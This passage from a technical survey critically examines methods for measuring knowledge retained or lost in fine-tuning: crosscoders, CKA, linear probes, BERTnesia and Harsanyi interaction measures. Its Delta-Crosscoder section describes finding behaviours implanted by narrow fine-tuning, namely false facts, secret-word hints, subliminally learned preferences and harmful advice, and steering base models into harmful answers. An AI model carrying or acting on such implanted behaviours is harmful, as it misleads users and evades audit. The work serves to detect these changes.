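| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
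| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, the important latents shifted from those for particular words and word fragments to those for broader grammatical categories. Accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about chance to over 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the important latents kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, several early latents worked in only one language, while more of the important latents in the final checkpoint worked across languages, especially those with Latin script.

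Relative effects can show when a latent matters, but not how large its effect is. Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give the same relative effects as 2, 6 and 2. Since the formula ignores signs, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would seem to have a constant role.

Bayazit and colleagues also trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty. If the penalty wrongly shrank a latent's direction to zero at one checkpoint, switching off the latent there would have no effect, and the relative effect would also be wrong. The preposition latent may be new at the last checkpoint, or the crosscoder may have used other latents for prepositions earlier. Pythia may also have represented prepositions all along but only later begun to use them for agreement. The scaling test of Minder and colleagues could help decide between these explanations.

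### Finding small changes with Delta-Crosscoder

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its activations. Suppose the activations are (10, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0.1) afterwards. A crosscoder that ignores the new component has a squared error of only 0.01, compared with a total squared length of 200.01 for the two activations, so learning a latent for that component would barely reduce the training loss.

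Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that concerns only the difference. If a and b are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, z the latent amounts, and D_base and D_ft the two sets of directions, the term is

‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖².

In the example, the shared component cancels and the difference is (0, 0.1). A dictionary that ignores this difference misses everything that this term measures. The researchers also reserve 20 percent of the latents for shared concepts and exclude them from this term, so the other 80 percent must account for the difference. For part of the training data, they have each model answer general prompts and then run both models on the resulting texts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to find.

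Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One gave hints about the secret word "gold", one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, and others gave harmful advice. For each model, Kassem and colleagues selected the three latents with the most one-sided lengths among those not reserved for shared concepts. They then added or subtracted each latent's direction while the model generated text, and examined the texts that activated the latent most.

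Crosscoders trained with the new loss yielded a latent linked to the trained behaviour for all ten models, while earlier designs did so for between four and six. This is strong evidence that the new loss helps find narrow changes. The crosscoders' training data included the fine-tuning texts by default when these were available, but leaving them out did not change the results qualitatively. The weakest case was the preference for cats, where adding the latent made the original model mention animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

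A method designed to emphasise differences might also produce false ones. To test this, the researchers applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent outside the shared group had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both copies, and none affected behaviour. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no difference to fit. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, which would change its activations without adding any particular new behaviour.

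The number of latents outside the shared group can't measure how much a model learned, because the researchers fix that share at 80 percent in advance. The informative results are which latents have one-sided lengths and what happens when someone changes them.

Some of these latents also affected the original models. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly denied that bakers recommend 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the cake latent's direction to its activations. Adding a direction from the harmful-advice models made the original models give harmful answers too. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability behind these answers was already present but normally inactive. In that case, fine-tuning changed when the model used the direction. A latent can therefore be new in a layer's activations even though later layers could already respond to its direction.

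## Measuring retained knowledge from probes and outputs

Some measures of retained knowledge compare whole layers, count correct answers, or divide a network's output among parts of its input. These measures use neither named concepts nor a learned dictionary.

### One number for a whole layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure of how similar two layers are. To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same inputs through both and stores the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version of CKA is

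‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 if fine-tuning only rotates the layer or rescales all of it equally.

A lower CKA shows that a layer's representation changed, but not which concept was affected. Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates, "dog" and "grass", that vary equally across the images. CKA falls to 0.71 whether fine-tuning erases "dog" or "grass". CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most. If "grass" has 100 times the variance of "dog", erasing "dog" leaves CKA above 0.999, while erasing "grass" lowers it to 0.01. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that a network kept any particular concept.

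### Probe accuracy in fine-tuned CLIP models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measured forgetting by the change in what a linear probe can do. For a dataset D that played no part in the fine-tuning,

Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning − probe accuracy on D before.

They call a negative value "concept forgetting." They train a new probe at each checkpoint because fine-tuning CLIP's image network can misalign it with the text network, even if the images remain easy to tell apart.

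They fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on ten image datasets, one at a time. They also tested a penalty on the squared distance between old and new features from several layers. The table gives the average Δ over the other datasets, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the feature penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −11.12 | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −8.76 | +2.64 |
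| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −5.72 | +1.32 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −1.60 | +1.18 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | +0.35 |

Fine-tuning on the narrowest tasks caused the largest losses of accuracy on other datasets. The penalty prevented most of this loss and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most about half a point. Part of the improvement came from training the last layer first, which reduced the loss after fine-tuning on house numbers from 11.12 to 8.73 points even without the penalty. Larger models lost less accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average loss on five other datasets was 3.02 points for this model and 2.33 for a larger CLIP transformer.

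Probe accuracy can probably rise without new knowledge of the subject, although Mukhoti and colleagues read a positive Δ as a gain in knowledge. Fine-tuning on satellite images with the penalty raised probe accuracy on house numbers by 3.03 points. A model wouldn't learn to read digits from satellite images, so its features more likely became easier for a linear probe to use. If so, probe accuracy can presumably also fall without an equal loss of knowledge.

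Δ is also a net figure, so losses on some images and gains on others cancel out.

### Facts forgotten and acquired by BERT

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, avoided this cancellation by following individual facts. They gave the language model BERT about 52,000 sentences, each with one word hidden, such as "Berlin" in "The capital of Germany is Berlin". They trained a separate decoder for each of BERT's 12 layers to predict the hidden words. They counted a fact as known to a model if the decoder for at least one layer ranked the right word first.

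Searching all the layers can find facts that the last layer alone would miss. For Rocky Balboa's birthplace, the decoder on layer 10 correctly ranked "Philadelphia" first, but the one on the last layer ranked it 26th. Wallat and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if a decoder can recover it from some layer of BERT but from no layer of the fine-tuned model. They count a fact as newly acquired in the reverse case.

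They fine-tuned BERT on two collections of text, SQuAD and the much larger MS MARCO, using several tasks. The percentages below are relative to the knowledge measured in BERT before fine-tuning, averaged over four sets of facts.

| Fine-tuning task | Forgotten | Acquired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions, SQuAD 1.1 | 55% | 16% |
| Answering questions, SQuAD 2 (some unanswerable) | 53% | 19% |
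| Predicting hidden words, SQuAD | 24% | 22% |
| Predicting hidden words, MS MARCO | 42% | 31% |
| Ranking passages, MS MARCO | 35% | 17% |

In the third row, the model's total fell by only about 2 percent, but it lost nearly a quarter of the old facts, which a net score would not show. The count also satisfies both sums that an exact measure needs, because each fact is preserved, forgotten or acquired. The averages give a set of 305 sentences the same weight as one of 34,017, so they need some care.

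Correct answers don't reliably show what a model knows. Among 5,528 facts about people's births and deaths, BERT's last layer got about 550 right (10 percent). After fine-tuning to predict hidden words in SQuAD, the model got about 150 new ones right, or 27 percent as many. But when Wallat and colleagues searched SQuAD for texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, they found such texts for only about 28 of the 5,528 facts (0.51 percent). Their search was imperfect, but most of the newly correct answers probably didn't come from SQuAD. BERT may have already held some of these facts in a form that the decoders couldn't read. Others may be lucky guesses, since BERT tends to predict that a person with a French-sounding name is French.

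The same doubt applies to forgetting, because a fact counts as forgotten if the right word drops from first place to second. Fine-tuning for question answering also made it harder to predict ordinary hidden words from the model's activations, so some of the 55 percent may reflect difficulty with the decoders' task rather than lost facts. That difficulty can't explain the losses in the two models trained to predict hidden words, which got better at the task overall but still lost facts. Retraining the decoders on the unchanged BERT would show how many facts they gain or lose by chance. Wallat and colleagues found that decoders with random starting weights performed about as well overall, but this doesn't show that they got the same facts right.

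Outputs are more informative if researchers know everything there was to learn. Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one of the four levels of their artificial grammar and fine-tuned models on the changed grammar. After an initial adjustment, the prediction error approached what would be expected from a model that could use only the rules below the change. When they replaced the lowest level, the error was close to that of random guessing. Researchers don't have a complete list of rules like this for photographs or English.

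### Dividing an output among sets of patches

Jiang and colleagues start from the network's output and divide it among parts of the input. For an image x, the score is the log-odds of the correct class,

v(x) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the network gives that class. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.95 gives about 2.9.

The next step is to mask parts of the image. Let N be the set of all patches under study and T any subset of it. The masked image x_T keeps the patches in T and replaces the others with a baseline value, here the average over the dataset. In text, a special placeholder replaces the hidden words. The interaction of a set of patches S is then

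I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T),

where |S| is the number of patches in S. For two patches a and b, this is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing visible). John Harsanyi introduced the formula in game theory in 1963 to measure what a group of players earns beyond the earnings of its smaller groups, and it is known as the Harsanyi dividend. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes it as the effect of a set after subtracting whatever its smaller subsets already explain.

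In this invented example, a network tries to recognise a dog from two patches:

| Visible patches | Score v | Interaction I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Ear | −1 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |
| Snout | 0 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Ear and snout | 3 | 3 − (−1) − 0 + (−2) = 2 |

The ear alone adds 1, the snout alone adds 2, and their combination adds another 2. The four interactions sum to 3, the score of the full image.

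### Preserved, discarded and new strength

To compare two checkpoints, Jiang and colleagues compute I_pre(S) for the pre-trained network, using the scores of the linear classifier they added to it, and I_fine(S) for the fine-tuned one. For every set of patches,

K_preserve = min(|I_pre|, |I_fine|) if both have the same sign, and 0 otherwise,

K_discard = |I_pre| − K_preserve,

K_new = |I_fine| − K_preserve.

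| I before | I after | Preserved | Discarded | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In theory, this meets the requirements for an exact measure. A set of patches is the same item at both checkpoints, every amount is in log-odds, and both sums hold by definition. Rotating a layer and compensating in the next one does not change the result, because the measure depends only on the output.

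Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four image networks pre-trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers) on bird species, CIFAR-10 and car models. They also fine-tuned BERT and the smaller DistilBERT to tell positive from negative film reviews. The discarded interaction strength was more than twice the preserved strength. Fine-tuning discarded more of the complex interactions (those among many patches or words) than of the simple ones, and most of the newly learned interactions were complex too.

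Jiang and colleagues then trained the same architectures from scratch on the new tasks and measured how much of the preserved strength these networks also had. The average was between 13 and 45 percent. They conclude that pre-training supplies useful knowledge that networks can hardly learn from a small dataset, which helps explain why fine-tuned networks are more accurate. The fine-tuned networks' interactions also approached their final pattern faster and more steadily than those of the networks trained from scratch.

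### How much would chance preserve?

These results would be easier to interpret with a chance level. For a rough estimate, suppose the interactions of two networks are unrelated, with strengths drawn from the same normal distribution around zero. Their signs agree half the time, and when they do, the smaller of the two strengths averages 59 percent of the typical strength. About 29 percent would then count as preserved and 71 percent as discarded, so the discarded part would be 2.4 times the preserved part.

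"More than twice" is therefore close to the ratio that two unrelated networks would produce. Fine-tuning may still have preserved some knowledge, since real interactions don't follow one normal distribution and the simple ones were preserved better than the complex ones. But the ratio alone can't show that a network discarded most of its knowledge. By a similar calculation, a third unrelated network would appear to have learned about 40 percent of the preserved strength, which is within the reported range of 13 to 45 percent.

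Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) found similar evidence in real networks. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, they trained two VGG-16s on separate halves of a dataset of small photographs. They counted an interaction as shared if it was strong in both networks and had the same sign. Shared interactions made up only 42.7 percent of the positive strength and 31.6 percent of the negative, even though both networks had learned the same task. The share was over 70 percent for single patches but about 33 percent for sets of six.

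Complex interactions agree poorly even without a change of task, and noise may be one reason. The interaction of a set of k patches combines 2^k scores. If each score has an independent random error of size σ, the error of the interaction is σ × 2^(k/2), which is 2σ for two patches and 16σ for eight. Some of the complex knowledge that networks seemed to discard and relearn may be this error. Fine-tuning the same network twice with different random seeds would give a direct estimate of the noise.

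### The exact sum and the sparse one

Jiang and colleagues treat interactions as a network's knowledge mainly because the interactions add up exactly to the output for every way of masking the image, and because only a few of them are strong.

We can't learn anything about neural networks from the exact sum, because it holds for any function, including a network with random weights. If the four scores in the ear and snout example were 7, 1, 12 and 4, the interactions would be 7, −6, 5 and −2, which still sum to the last score, 4. With n patches there are 2ⁿ masked images and 2ⁿ interactions, so the formula rewrites one list of numbers as another of the same length.

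There is good empirical evidence for sparsity. Zhang and colleagues used a later version of the method that also allows OR interactions, which contribute if at least one patch or phrase in the set is visible. Ten patches or phrases give 2,048 possible interactions. The average number of strong ones ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and the strongest 100 reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). The fitting procedure makes a sparse result easier to get, since it has 2,048 numbers to match 1,024 outputs and favors solutions with small total strength. Even so, 100 interactions couldn't reproduce 1,024 random outputs that well.

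It is less clear what can be inferred about the network from sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that sparsity follows from three conditions: very large sets have no interactions, the average score rises as more of the image becomes visible, and masking doesn't lower confidence too steeply. All three concern how the output responds to masking, and any sufficiently well-behaved function would meet them, whatever happens inside it.

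Other ways of dividing the output can also be sparse. *SPEX* (2025) describes the scores of deep networks as sparse in a Fourier basis, where each term depends on whether an odd or even number of parts in a set are masked. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) notes that a pattern requiring d parts together is a single term in the AND basis but takes 2^d terms in the Fourier basis. Conversely, one odd-or-even pattern over three parts takes eight AND terms. If both bases describe a network briefly, we can't use brevity to determine which terms the network itself uses.

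The choice of basis also affects the amounts. Suppose a network adds 1 to its score if any of three patches is visible. Representing this rule with AND interactions only, as in Jiang and colleagues' formula, takes seven interactions of strength 1, some positive and some negative. If fine-tuning makes the network rely on just the first patch, one of the seven remains, so the measure is 1 unit preserved and 6 discarded. The score of the full image does not change. The network has lost its ability to cope when the first patch is hidden, but it is hard to see why that should count as six times as much knowledge as it kept.

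Researchers who work on interactions have acknowledged part of this problem. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn, when discussing other explanation methods, that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same reasoning. The warning also applies to interactions. Zhang and colleagues write that interactions are not the only possible representation and not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

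### Masks, patches and the added classifier

The amounts also depend on what replaces a hidden patch. Suppose a score is the product of two numbers, each measuring how well one patch matches a dog, and both are 1 in the photograph. If masking a patch lowers its match to 0, the only interaction is between the two patches, with strength 1. If the replacement still looks a little like a dog and lowers the match only to 0.5, the scores are 0.25 with nothing visible, 0.5 with either patch and 1 with both. Each patch alone now has an interaction of strength 0.25, and so does the pair. Changing the replacement has turned part of a complex interaction into simple ones, although the network is the same.

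Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that sparsity depends partly on these baseline values, which they adjust to make the interactions sparser. The sum is exact for any choice of baseline, so checking it won't detect a bad one. Using the same baseline at both checkpoints only partly solves this, because fine-tuning can change how a network responds to the replacement patches.

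The computation required limits how many patches a researcher can study. An image with 25 patches has over 33 million masked versions, so Jiang and colleagues use only a small number of patches or words. Zhang and colleagues divide an image into 25 blocks and select the ten with the highest average activation, while Ren, Zhang and colleagues pick ten patches at random. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the other 15 blocks stay visible, so a complex interaction can look like a simple one. For example, if the ear is among the ten and the snout isn't, their joint effect looks like an effect of the ear alone.

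The result also depends on the classifier added to the pre-trained network. Suppose a network sorts reviews into positive and negative, and one interaction has strength 0.5 both before and after fine-tuning, so all of it counts as preserved. Doubling the added classifier's weights and bias leaves every predicted label the same but doubles the log-odds, which raises the interaction's strength before fine-tuning to 1.0. Now 0.5 counts as preserved and 0.5 as discarded. How strongly the training procedure penalises large weights can therefore change how much knowledge seems to be lost. Jiang and colleagues could test this by repeating the comparison with several classifiers of similar accuracy.

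### Sets of patches without names

An interaction is a set of positions in one image. Patches 3 and 7 may show an ear and a snout in one photograph and two pieces of lawn in the next. Jiang and colleagues group interactions by the number of patches involved and average their strengths over images, so their results show how much simple or complex knowledge a network kept, but not what that knowledge was about.

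Ren, Gao and colleagues, who developed the method, leave this question aside. They propose to "ignore cognitive issues" and look only for a small set of patterns that explains the scores. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) calls such interactions "interactive concepts" but notes that earlier work hadn't shown convincingly that they match human concepts.

Interactions can be compared across images if people label the parts first. Zhang and colleagues divided 50 photographs of people with glasses into nine facial parts, such as the nose and the left eye. A list of the 100 most common interactions covered 83 percent of the strong interactions in an average photograph. For 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, a similar list covered 69 percent. These results are decent evidence that a network combines the same parts in different examples, but labeling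 the parts requires human annotation, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### Interactions in the course of training

Later work has mostly followed interactions through a single training run. Ren, Zhang and colleagues describe two phases. A network with random weights mainly has interactions among a medium number of patches. In the first phase, training removes these and strengthens the simple ones. In the second, it gradually adds more complex ones. The second phase begins at about the time the network starts to do better on its training data than on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports the same association. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, distinguish three phases, and find that interactions become more complex and generalise less well in the second and third.

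This suggests that some of the large amount of new complex knowledge Jiang and colleagues found in fine-tuned networks could be overfitting, since their fine-tuning datasets were much smaller than ImageNet. Comparing the networks at several points during fine-tuning, alongside their error on new images, could separate overfitting from knowledge that generalizes.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) sorts a language model's interactions into removed, preserved and newly emerged ones at different steps of supervised fine-tuning, and assesses each group by its complexity and how well it generalises. Language models predict the next word both before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can apply the same score to both checkpoints and avoid the earlier problem of having to fit a new classifier to the first.
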